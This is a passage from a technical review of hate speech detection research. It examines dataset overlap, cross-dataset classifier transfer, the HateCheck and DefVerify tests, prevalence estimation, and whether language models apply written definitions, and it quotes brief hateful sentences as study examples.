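Some of the 29 datasets also overlap. Jha and Mamidi (2017) took 14,937 of their tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. A 2016 dataset by Waseem shares 2,876 tweets with that earlier dataset, but different annotators labeled them. HateCheck is also one of the 29, so it can't serve as an independent test of a classifier trained on all of them.

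Pooling datasets can't fill a gap that they all share. Tonneau and colleagues worked out the author's country for about 50,000 of the English tweets and found that most came from the United States and Britain. Far fewer came from India, Nigeria and Pakistan than their numbers of English speakers would suggest. The Fulani, for instance, are a frequent target of online hate in Nigeria but not in Britain or the United States, so a classifier trained on the pooled data would probably have few examples of such hate to learn from.

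Researchers already use the supersets as benchmarks. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, uses the English one alongside another merged dataset. To test how well the supersets' labels fitted the United Nations' definition, Liartis and colleagues had people with experience of work on hate speech or online safety relabel 600 English and 400 French tweets. The majority label matched the original for 66% of the English tweets and 57% of the French ones.

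These figures are low. Half of the English tweets were hateful by the new labels, so random labels would have matched 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore only (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32. The French figure is barely above chance. Many English tweets had a "not hate" label although they clearly demeaned a group, while many French tweets had a "hate" label although they were only aggressive.

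The team picked tweets to cover a wide range of targets, so the sample doesn't provide an error rate for the supersets as a whole. The team also counted attacks based on occupation, addiction and physical appearance, which many of the original definitions leave out. Even so, a high score on a superset would partly show that a classifier had learned labels these annotators often rejected.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar datasets

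In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. Early tests used several generations of older classifiers. Swamy and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on balanced datasets did better on other datasets. According to a summary by Khurana and colleagues, Fortuna and colleagues (2021) found that the type of classifier and the nature of the categories were decisive in how well a classifier did on other datasets, and that classifiers that scored well on their own dataset tended to score well on others.

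More recent results from Paschalides and colleagues give less reason to trust the home score. The table shows the macro-F1 of DistilBERT, a small language model, after they trained it on three datasets in turn:

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on Dynamic | Tested on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.80 | – | 0.845 |
| MHS | 0.80–0.82 | 0.429 | 0.273 |
| HateXplain | 0.80–0.82 | 0.461 | 0.334 |

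The classifiers score almost the same on their own datasets, but their scores on HateCheck range from 0.273 to 0.845. The lowest score, from the classifier trained on MHS, is below the 0.41 that labelling every sentence as hateful would score, and only slightly above the 0.24 for labelling every sentence as harmless. If that classifier raised no false alarms, it must have found only about 3% of the hateful sentences.

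Different definitions can't plausibly explain most of this failure. HateCheck's hateful sentences include blunt statements of hatred towards women, Black people and gay people, which MHS's definition also covers. The texts differ much more than the definitions do. MHS consists of real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, whereas HateCheck's sentences are artificial and average about nine words. Hate makes up 24% of the MHS test comments and 69% of HateCheck. The annotators and their instructions also differed.

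The success of the classifier trained on Dynamic is equally hard to interpret. It could come from the fairly similar definitions in Dynamic and HateCheck, which share some authors, or from the similar texts. People wrote the texts in both datasets to expose classifiers' weaknesses, and many come in pairs that differ by a small edit. Only 0.05% of Dynamic matches HateCheck, so copying doesn't explain the result.

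Khurana and colleagues showed that the share of hateful texts in the training data can affect how well a classifier transfers to other datasets, even when the definition of hate stays the same. Cutting Dynamic's training set from about 33,000 texts to 14,000 didn't change the results much. But when they instead removed most of the hateful texts, leaving only 10% of the set hateful, the classifier did much worse on other datasets, even though the texts still came from the same writers and followed the same guidelines.

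Isolating the effect of a definition requires the same texts labelled under two definitions. Caselli and colleagues came close when they relabelled the OLID tweets for abuse instead of offensiveness. Training on the new labels instead of the old ones raised a classifier's macro-F1 on HatEval by 6 points. But the annotators had also changed, and one comparison can't establish a typical effect. Still, the gain is small compared with the 54 points that Paschalides and colleagues' classifiers lost in the worst case.

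### HateCheck's 29 tests

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck because a single score doesn't show what a classifier gets wrong. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. From this they came up with 59 abilities to test, and kept 29 for which they could write short English sentences with a clear label. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

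Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and hate disguised by odd spelling. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Most sentences come from templates, so "I hate [group]" appears once for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. The team removed 22 sentences because fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. It also removed other sentences made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

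Röttger and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on Davidson's tweets and another on Founta's. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classifier labelled correctly on some of the tests.

| Test | Example | Correct label | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike | "I hate immigrants." | Hateful | 89% | 91% |
| Extra spaces | "I h a t e immigrants." | Hateful | 44% | 38% |
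| Swearing at nobody | "What a bloody awful Monday." | Not hateful | 99% | 100% |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two immigrants." | Not hateful | 21% | 59% |
| Rejected hate | "No immigrant deserves to die." | Not hateful | 13% | 12% |
| Quoted hate | "It's hurtful to say 'immigrants are scum'." | Not hateful | 27% | 33% |

Both classifiers could tell swearing from hate, but they often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. Overall, they labelled 63% and 60% of the sentences correctly, whereas flagging every sentence would have got 69% right. Both results convert to a macro-F1 of about 0.56, down from 0.71 and 0.70 on the datasets the classifiers were trained on.

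One failure probably comes from the labels. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified only 35% of the template sentences that mention women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. Converting the dataset to two labels had put sexism that annotators considered merely offensive under "not hateful". The classifier trained on Founta's tweets instead did poorly on sentences that mention disabled people, with 37% correct. Since both classifiers use the same model, the difference must come from the training data.

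A good result on HateCheck is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Röttger and colleagues warn, passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks that particular weakness. A classifier that recognises "I hate immigrants" may still miss the remark about garden tools and the "new arrivals". Multilingual HateCheck mostly uses 27 tests for its ten languages. It drops the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

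### DefVerify: testing classifiers against their own definitions

HateCheck's labels follow HateCheck's definition, so it can penalise a classifier for correctly applying a different one. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, for example, has no reason to flag an attack on disabled people. Khurana and colleagues designed DefVerify to correct for this. It has three steps:

1. Break down the dataset's definition using the five criteria that Khurana and colleagues had set out in 2022, except the one about the speaker, because the datasets don't identify speakers. Each feature is included, excluded or not mentioned.
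2. Tag HateCheck's sentences with the same features, change their labels to fit the definition, and test a classifier trained on the dataset. Khurana and colleagues left out the spelling tests and added sentences about men and white people, as well as offensive sentences for datasets with an offensive class.
3. Search the training data for possible causes of any failures.

Khurana and colleagues applied the procedure to six datasets, training two BERT-family models on each. They expected at least 80% accuracy on any feature that a definition covers, because HateCheck's sentences are plain. They made no prediction for features that a definition doesn't mention.

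| Training dataset | Named in the definition | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Attacks based on race and gender | Did badly on both; often labelled racism as sexism |
| Davidson | Incitement to violence or hatred, insults to groups | Did well only on violence |
| Founta | Incitement to hatred, insults to groups | Had average results on both |
| MHS | A wide range of groups, including dominant ones | Missed much of the hate against them; did well on violence |
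| HateXplain | Race, religion, gender and sexual orientation | Labelled most hateful sentences as not hateful |
| Dynamic | Marginalised groups, but not white people | Did well on most features; wrongly flagged insults to white people |

Only the classifiers trained on Dynamic mostly labelled sentences as their dataset's definition required. Those trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset correctly treated attacks on disabled and gay people as outside its scope. But this could result from labelling most sentences "neither", so it isn't evidence that they had learned the scope.

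The training data offer some explanations. The word "black" appeared in only 64 of Waseem and Hovy's training tweets, 11 of which were racist. Fewer than 1% of the tweets mentioned trans people, and only two of those were labelled sexist. The definition therefore covered kinds of abuse that the search for tweets had found few examples of. Many sexist tweets also contained phrases such as "I'm not sexist", so the classifiers may have learned to detect the phrase rather than the prejudice.

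For HateXplain, part of the problem was the three-label scheme. When Khurana and colleagues removed the offensive class from the training data, accuracy generally improved for the targeted groups. The classifiers had presumably been labelling some hateful test sentences as offensive, which counts as an error. They still performed poorly on calls for discrimination.

Khurana and colleagues also looked for a link between similar definitions and successful transfer and found none, but they measured only the share of the other dataset's hate that a classifier detected. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The classifiers trained on Dynamic detected 90% of the hate in Davidson's dataset and 95% in HateXplain's, but without the false-alarm rates, it is impossible to tell how much of this came from a tendency to flag posts whether or not they were hateful.

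The procedure depends on judgement at several points, such as deciding what a vague definition includes, and the keyword searches can only suggest causes of the failures. But the tests used simple sentences, so the failures are hard to attribute to differences of interpretation.

### Leaderboards and estimates of how much hate there is

A top leaderboard position on Davidson's or MHS's test set shows that a classifier reproduces that dataset's labels on similar posts, but not that it will work on a platform with different rules and users. Paschalides and colleagues found that model rankings changed from one dataset to the next, even among models that hadn't been trained on any of their four datasets.

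The choice of measure can also determine which of two similar classifiers ranks higher. On HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues' classifier trained on Davidson's tweets was 3 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on Founta's, but their macro-F1 scores were practically equal. The first finds more of the hate, while the second raises fewer false alarms. Rankings on a merged benchmark also depend on the conversion rule. A classifier that flags insults to individuals would gain points under the "abuse" rule and lose them under the "hate" rule, so a leaderboard is hard to interpret if its rule isn't published.

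The share of hate in a merged collection, such as MetaHate's 20.6%, doesn't measure how common hate is on social media, because it depends on which posts the original teams collected and on the conversion rule. The treatment of borderline posts can matter just as much. In Liartis and colleagues' English sample, the share of hateful tweets ranged from 27% to 64% depending on how they resolved these cases.

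The usual alternative is to run a classifier on a large sample of posts and correct for its errors. If p is the true share of hate, r is the classifier's recall and f is the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = p × r + (1 − p) × f

and so

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if r and f are accurate for the posts being measured. Suppose a classifier has a recall (r) of 0.75 and a false alarm rate (f) of 0.02 on its home dataset. On a new platform where 3% of posts are hateful, its recall falls to 0.25 while its false alarm rate stays the same, so it flags 0.03 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 2.69% of posts. A researcher who uses the home figures would estimate that (0.0269 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02) = 0.9% of posts are hateful, less than a third of the true share. If recall had stayed at 0.75 but the false alarm rate had risen to 0.05, the estimate would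 be 7%.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. A researcher who used the classifier trained on Davidson's tweets would probably underestimate hatred of women relative to hatred of other groups, even if they knew its overall error rate.

To get the right values, the researcher has to label a random sample from the new platform under the chosen definition. That takes a lot of work when hate is rare. If 3% of posts are hateful, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 30 hateful posts from which to estimate recall, and far fewer for any single target group.

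## Whether a language model follows the definition it is given

A platform with its own rule on hate rarely has posts labelled according to that rule, and labelling enough of them takes a long time. Zero-shot classification with a language model seems to avoid this work. A moderator writes the definition into a prompt, and the model labels each post without being given any labelled examples. If the rule changes, the moderator only has to edit the prompt. But this works only if the model applies the written definition rather than a notion of hate it acquired in training.

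### Definitions assembled from parts

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis and colleagues tested whether the content of a definition affects a model's answers. They used three fairly small models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL. Each model labelled 3,901 texts from each of the datasets HateCheck, Dynamic and MHS.

One prompt contained no definition, and another contained the dataset's own. The rest used definitions that the team assembled from the 14 elements of its taxonomy. The team started with a basic definition and added detail about the form of communication, the target or the hostile content. It then added further elements, such as a list of characteristics or a sentence on implicit hate, to the version that worked best for each model and dataset. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

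| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best assembled definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| Dynamic | Llama 3 | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic | Mistral | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.622 |
| Dynamic | Flan-T5 | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| MHS | Llama 3 | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
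| MHS | Mistral | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.782 |
| MHS | Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.755 |

Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt lowered the score in five of the nine cases. The largest fall was 0.08 in macro-F1, for Llama 3 on HateCheck. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in Llama 3's training data, which could explain the model's high score without a definition. It is less clear why a model that had memorised the answers would score lower when given a definition.

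The last column overstates how well the assembled definitions work, because it shows only the best of 16, chosen by their results on the same texts. Even so, in three cases the model did worse with the best definition than with none.

Adding a sentence saying that hate can be implicit, for example through irony or stereotypes, raised Mistral's score on HateCheck from 0.769 to 0.807 and on Dynamic from 0.561 to 0.610. The same sentence lowered Llama 3's score on all three datasets by 1 to 2 points and hardly affected Flan-T5. The errors the models already made probably explain much of this difference. Mistral tended to miss hate, so widening the category would help it, while Llama 3 already tended to flag harmless texts.

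With a definition that mentioned implicit hate, Mistral made fewer errors than with no definition on both HateCheck's harder hateful sentences (16% instead of 19%) and harmless sentences that resemble hate (28% instead of 35%). A general shift towards flagging more texts can't explain both improvements, because it would increase errors on the harmless sentences. A sentence about exceptions worked more like a shift towards flagging fewer texts, reducing errors on the harmless sentences to 23% but raising them on the harder hateful ones to 29%.

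Wording also affected scores when the content of the definition stayed the same. According to Melis and colleagues, MHS's own definition contains exactly the same elements as their basic one, yet Llama 3 scored 0.742 on MHS with MHS's definition and 0.707 with the basic one. This gap is larger than the 1 to 2 points that Llama 3 lost when the definition mentioned implicit hate, so a researcher who tests only one wording of each definition can't be sure that a difference in scores comes from the content.

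### The same texts with and without a definition

Paschalides and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models. They focused on structured decision models, which take a question and a fixed set of answers and return one answer with a score for each option. They tested six configurations: Jev (a commercial service), Laya, Decider, Bespoke-Nimble, and two versions of SemIf, an interface that reads the answer from a general language model, using two sizes of Qwen3.5. For comparison, they also tested CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies; BART, an older zero-shot classifier; and two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol.

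The test sets came from Dynamic, MHS, HateXplain and HateCheck and contained 12,975 texts in total. The six configurations and CoPE labelled every text twice, once with only the label names and once with the dataset's definition and a description of each label. The table shows how many points of macro-F1 each model gained or lost when it received the definition, and the share of its labels that changed.

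| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.5 | −2.7 | +3.9 | +0.1 | 3–11% |
| Laya | −4.4 | +1.1 | +2.7 | −2.8 | 8–12% |
| Decider | +3.3 | −1.0 | −4.7 | +5.8 | 5–16% |
| SemIf, smaller Qwen | +0.7 | −1.2 | +19.7 | +1.5 | 6–28% |
| SemIf, larger Qwen | −7.2 | +4.1 | +10.3 | −0.8 | 12–21% |
| Bespoke-Nimble | +5.3 | +3.3 | −1.4 | −3.7 | 6–21% |
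| CoPE | −2.3 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −2.1 | 3–10% |

Of these 28 comparisons, eight are statistically significant gains, eight are significant losses and 12 are inconclusive. The definitions clearly had an effect, but they were about as likely to reduce agreement with the gold labels as to increase it. A score could also stay nearly the same when many labels changed. On Dynamic, the definition changed 19% of the smaller Qwen model's labels, but its macro-F1 rose by only 0.7 points because the new errors nearly offset the corrections.

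In an earlier experiment, the team gave every dataset the same general definition, which none of the annotators had used. The results were just as mixed, and the general definition sometimes did better than the dataset's own. On MHS, it raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 17.5 points, while MHS's own definition lowered it by 1.2. A gain in agreement therefore doesn't show that the model has adopted the annotators' criteria. The model had been labelling almost every MHS comment as hate, so any instruction that made it more cautious would have raised its score.

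GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol always received the definition, so the experiment can't show how much it affected them. Sol had the highest scores on Dynamic (0.90), HateXplain (0.78) and HateCheck (0.98). On MHS it scored only 0.68, well below the 0.80 of Decider, a much smaller model that was mediocre on the other datasets. Jev came within 2 points of Sol on HateCheck at about 3% of the cost. A moderator could save a lot of money with a cheaper model, but would have to test it on posts labelled under the platform's own rule, since the rankings changed so much between datasets.

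### Offence, target and conduct

The models also had difficulty separating hate from offence, a distinction on which human annotators disagree. Paschalides and colleagues asked them to sort HateXplain's posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Sol scored highest among the models not trained on the dataset, with a macro-F1 of 0.60. Two simple classifiers trained on HateXplain's labels scored 0.63 and 0.64. Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hateful and 14% as normal, so it labelled fewer than half of them correctly.

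The instructions may be part of the cause, because they used Davidson's definition of hate as a proxy and described offensive language only as language that doesn't meet it. A model can't learn from this how severe an insult must be, whereas a classifier trained on the labels can at least imitate the annotators' threshold.

The team also tested whether the six decision-model configurations could identify separate features of a text:

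| Feature | Dataset | Lowest macro-F1 | Highest macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of seven groups the text refers to | HateCheck | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Whether hate targets a whole group or one member | HateCheck | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Kind of conduct, in six classes | Dynamic | 0.19 | 0.54 |

The first task is easy because most of HateCheck's sentences name the group. The third is hard partly because three of Dynamic's six classes together cover less than 5% of the texts, and partly because some classes overlap, as when a threat is only implied. The scores therefore don't prove that models generally understand targets better than conduct. But a moderator who wants threats to go straight to a human reviewer shouldn't rely on these models' conduct labels without checking them.

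Written definitions helped more here than in the hate-or-not task. Describing the classes roughly doubled Jev's scores for conduct and for distinguishing a group from one member. "Animosity" and "derogation" have special meanings in Dynamic that a model can't infer from the words, whereas every model has already learned roughly what "hate" means.

### One question for each criterion

If a model has trouble applying a whole definition, a moderator could ask it about each criterion separately. Paschalides and colleagues split each dataset's definition into questions and combined the answers using the fixed rules described earlier. Most of these rules require both abusive conduct and a target the definition covers.

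Splitting the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons on Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, and lowered it in 11. It lowered the score in 3 of 10 comparisons on HateCheck and never significantly raised it. Neither GPT model benefited on any dataset.

Requiring a text to meet several conditions reduces false alarms but also misses more hateful texts. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly for 90% of the hateful texts, and its errors are independent. The rule then finds only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. The benefit outweighed the loss for the smaller Qwen model on MHS, where splitting the definition corrected 1,255 false alarms. In 96% of these cases, the model had answered that the comment was abusive but not aimed at anyone's identity. The rule badly hurt Decider on HateCheck, where recall on hateful sentences fell from 0.76 to 0.17.

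For three of the models, the team also tried asking a single question and adjusting the cut-off for "hate" using 200 labelled texts. Splitting the definition did significantly better than this in one of nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. So anyone with a small set of labelled posts could get most of the benefit by asking one question and adjusting the cut-off. Splitting the definition also lets a reviewer see which condition decided the verdict, although not whether the model's answer on that condition was right.

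Girón and colleagues let a program learn how to combine the answers. Their system, xList-Hate, asks a language model ten questions about each text and never asks whether it is hate speech. The questions cover:

1. A protected target
2. Derogatory or hostile content
3. Slurs
4. Dehumanisation
5. Blaming a group for society's problems
6. Calls for discrimination or exclusion
7. Threats or wishes of harm
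8. Incitement to violence
9. Whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes or mocks it
10. Whether members of the group would probably feel attacked

Each question comes with an explanation and a few worked examples. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no checks, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. The researchers trained the tree on labelled datasets.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a system scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Across eight models and five datasets, the checklist beat a direct question in 37 of 40 comparisons, even though the tree had never been trained on the test dataset. On HateXplain, the AUC of a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters rose from 0.63 to 0.80. But the direct question included no definition or examples and involved no learning from labels, so the comparison can't show how much of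 the gain came from splitting the task. When the team instead trained the models on one dataset's labels and tested them on others, the trained models beat the checklist in 16 of 24 comparisons.

The tree also doesn't apply a definition of hate. Most definitions require a protected target, but the trees made little use of the question of whether there was one and relied mainly on dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. Girón and colleagues suggest that the question is redundant because dehumanising language nearly always targets a group. This is less convincing for threats, which can be aimed at anyone. In one of their examples, the tree correctly rejected a violent message to an individual without checking whether the victim belonged to a protected group.

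Girón and colleagues chose a learned tree to combine the answers because datasets apply different unwritten standards, and a tree can adapt to each. That makes it good at matching labels. A platform with a new rule would instead want a way of combining answers that stays fixed until somebody edits the rule.

### The notion of hate a model already has

Casanova and colleagues asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar each explanation was to the definition in each of six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences in difficulty between datasets. The correlation remained positive when the prompt included the definition, so supplying it didn't eliminate the advantage of models whose own explanations were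 closer to it.

The team also gave models definitions from the wrong dataset. Some covered only attacks on someone's identity, while others covered any disruptive behaviour. The table shows averages for some of these definitions, and its third column shows how much each one changed the share of texts that models flagged.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Share flagged | Stated confidence |
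|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | Reference | 88% |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments (narrow) | 82.6% | −7 points | 91% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, from Davidson (narrow) | 78.5% | −12 points | 88% |
| Toxicity in online games (broad) | 76.4% | +13 points | 89% |

The models flagged a smaller share of texts under the narrow definitions and a larger share under the broad one. But the wrong definitions changed accuracy less than one might expect, and accuracy was slightly higher with one of them than with the right ones. The models' existing notions therefore seem to limit the effect of a definition without overriding it.

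A moderator can't detect a mismatch by asking the model how sure it is. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the prompt contained. However, errors made with high confidence were harder to correct. Extra instructions or examples corrected 52% of errors made with moderate confidence, but only 21% of those made with confidence above 90%.

However, if a gold label conflicts with the dataset's definition, a model that applies the definition faithfully will appear stubborn.

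In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) counted how often a new policy changed a model's decision, rather than using gold labels. They first asked two small models, with no policy, whether a platform should remove each of 500 tweets from Davidson's dataset. They then gave the models a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics, and a restrictive one, which removes any slur or offensive content.

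With no policy, Llama 3.1 allowed 127 of the tweets. Under the restrictive policy, it changed its decision on 61 (48%) of them. Barreto and colleagues treat the unchanged decisions as resistance from the model's training.

This assumes that the restrictive policy requires the removal of all 127 tweets. The team's later figures imply that Davidson's annotators had labelled 99 of them neither hateful nor offensive, so those should stay up under the policy. That leaves only 28 to remove, so at least 33 of the 61 changes were removals that the policy didn't require.

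The problem became even clearer when the team fine-tuned the model on 1,500 examples labelled under the restrictive policy. The model then changed its decision on 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive tweets and on only five of the other 99. This is a large improvement by Davidson's labels, but the team's success rate, the share of decisions that changed, fell from 48% to 21%. Counting changes is no better than counting matches with gold labels unless someone has worked out which decisions the new policy should change.

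### CoPE: training on contradictory policies

Most models learn one notion of hate and then have to depart from it when given a different definition. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model from the company Zentropi that reads a policy and a text and answers 1 or 0. Its training data include the same texts with opposite labels under different policies, so the model has to use the policy and can't succeed just by learning which texts usually count as hateful.

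The method depends on policies that leave little room for interpretation. To produce one, the team followed these steps:

1. Write a policy and have a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning.
2. Have an automatic labelling tool based on GPT-4 label the same texts under both versions.
3. Review by hand only the texts that received different labels, and rewrite the policy to remove the ambiguity.
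4. Repeat until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

The team made four other versions of each finished policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some subject areas, it also made small changes to each policy, such as removing one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per area. The policies avoid criteria that a reader can't judge from the text, such as the writer's intention or whether a claim is true.

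Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variants kept out of its training, and scored each answer against the label for that policy. On hate speech, CoPE reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. On ETHOS, an outside dataset, both scored 0.84. CoPE did worse on harassment (0.73), although GPT-4o scored only 0.30.

Scoring against policy-specific labels improves on using one gold label for every definition. But the labels came mostly from the GPT-4 tool, and people checked only the texts on which its two readings differed. If the tool misread both versions of a policy in the same way, the mistake went into the training and test data. The test policies were also variants of the training policies, so they are easier than a rule written by an unrelated platform. In Karg's tests on platforms' rules, CoPE was the model that sometimes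 mistook criticism of an idea for an attack on people.

Paschalides and colleagues found that supplying the dataset's definition lowered CoPE's score on all four datasets, but only by about 2 points each. These results don't necessarily contradict the developers' claims, because the experiment compared CoPE's answers with the datasets' labels and can't show whether CoPE or the annotators misapplied the definitions.

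### Matching labels and following a definition

A model can match a gold label without using the definition it was given. For example, "I hate immigrants" is hateful under nearly any definition, so a model that ignored the definition would still label it correctly. A model can also follow the definition and contradict the gold label, because the label also reflects the annotators' own judgements.

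Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found each kind of failure in one experiment. They tested four recent language models, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview, on HateCheck sentences that differ only in the group they name. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often.

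The models' explanations also varied with the group named. Hy4 missed hate against women on 30 sentence templates. For 22 of these, it described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but when the same words named another group, it explained that they were an attack on a protected group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but they show that it didn't state the same criterion for every group.

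Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt, but the gap for women remained. One model also began to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't name, although HateCheck's labels include them. In the first case the model failed to follow the definition, while in the second it apparently applied the definition more literally than HateCheck's makers intended. Both reduce agreement with the labels, so readers can't distinguish them from the score alone.

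A better test would use the same texts under several definitions, as Paschalides and colleagues recommend, with a human label for each criterion. The table shows a small version of this test with invented posts. Rule A defines hate as insulting people for their sex or religion. Rule B adds age, and rule C is rule A but excludes men as a target.

| Post | Who is insulted | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
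|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslims are idiots." | Muslims | Hate | Hate | Hate |
| "Men are hopeless with children." | Men | Hate | Hate | Not hate |
| "Pensioners are useless." | Pensioners | Not hate | Hate | Not hate |
| "It's cruel to call Muslims idiots." | Nobody | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate |

The second and third posts test whether the model applies the rule it is given, because their correct labels change with the rule. The other two test whether the model changes its answer when it shouldn't. If the model calls the second post hateful under rule C, its answers about each criterion may show why. It may not have recognised men as the target, or it may have recognised them but ignored the exclusion.

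Posts whose correct label depends on the rule need a separate score, because an overall average can favor a model that ignores the rule it is given. Suppose rules A and B assign the same label to 90 of 100 posts and different labels to the other ten. A model that always applies rule A is right on all 100 posts under A and on 90 under B, an average of 95%. A second model applies whichever rule it receives but makes random errors on 8% of posts, so it averages 92%. On the ten posts whose labels differ, the first model is never right under both rules, while the second is right under both about 0.92 × 0.92 = 85% of the time. The second model is the better choice for someone who expects to revise the rule, although its average is lower.

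Each rule should also appear in more than one wording, because otherwise a change caused by the phrasing could be mistaken for a response to the rule. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, rephrasing a definition changed Llama 3's score by more than 3 points.

Parts of this test already exist. DefVerify changed HateCheck's labels to fit six datasets' definitions, but used the new labels to test trained classifiers. Zufall and colleagues label target and incitement separately, so their labels can yield verdicts under several laws. CoPE's developers have labels for many policies, but they report average scores without separating the texts whose labels change from one policy to another.

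The test is only as reliable as the human answers to each criterion. Annotators usually agree on whether a post names pensioners, but they agree much less on whether "I count my garden tools now" implies that immigrants steal. If they are split, a model's answer can't show whether it followed a rule on implicit hate.
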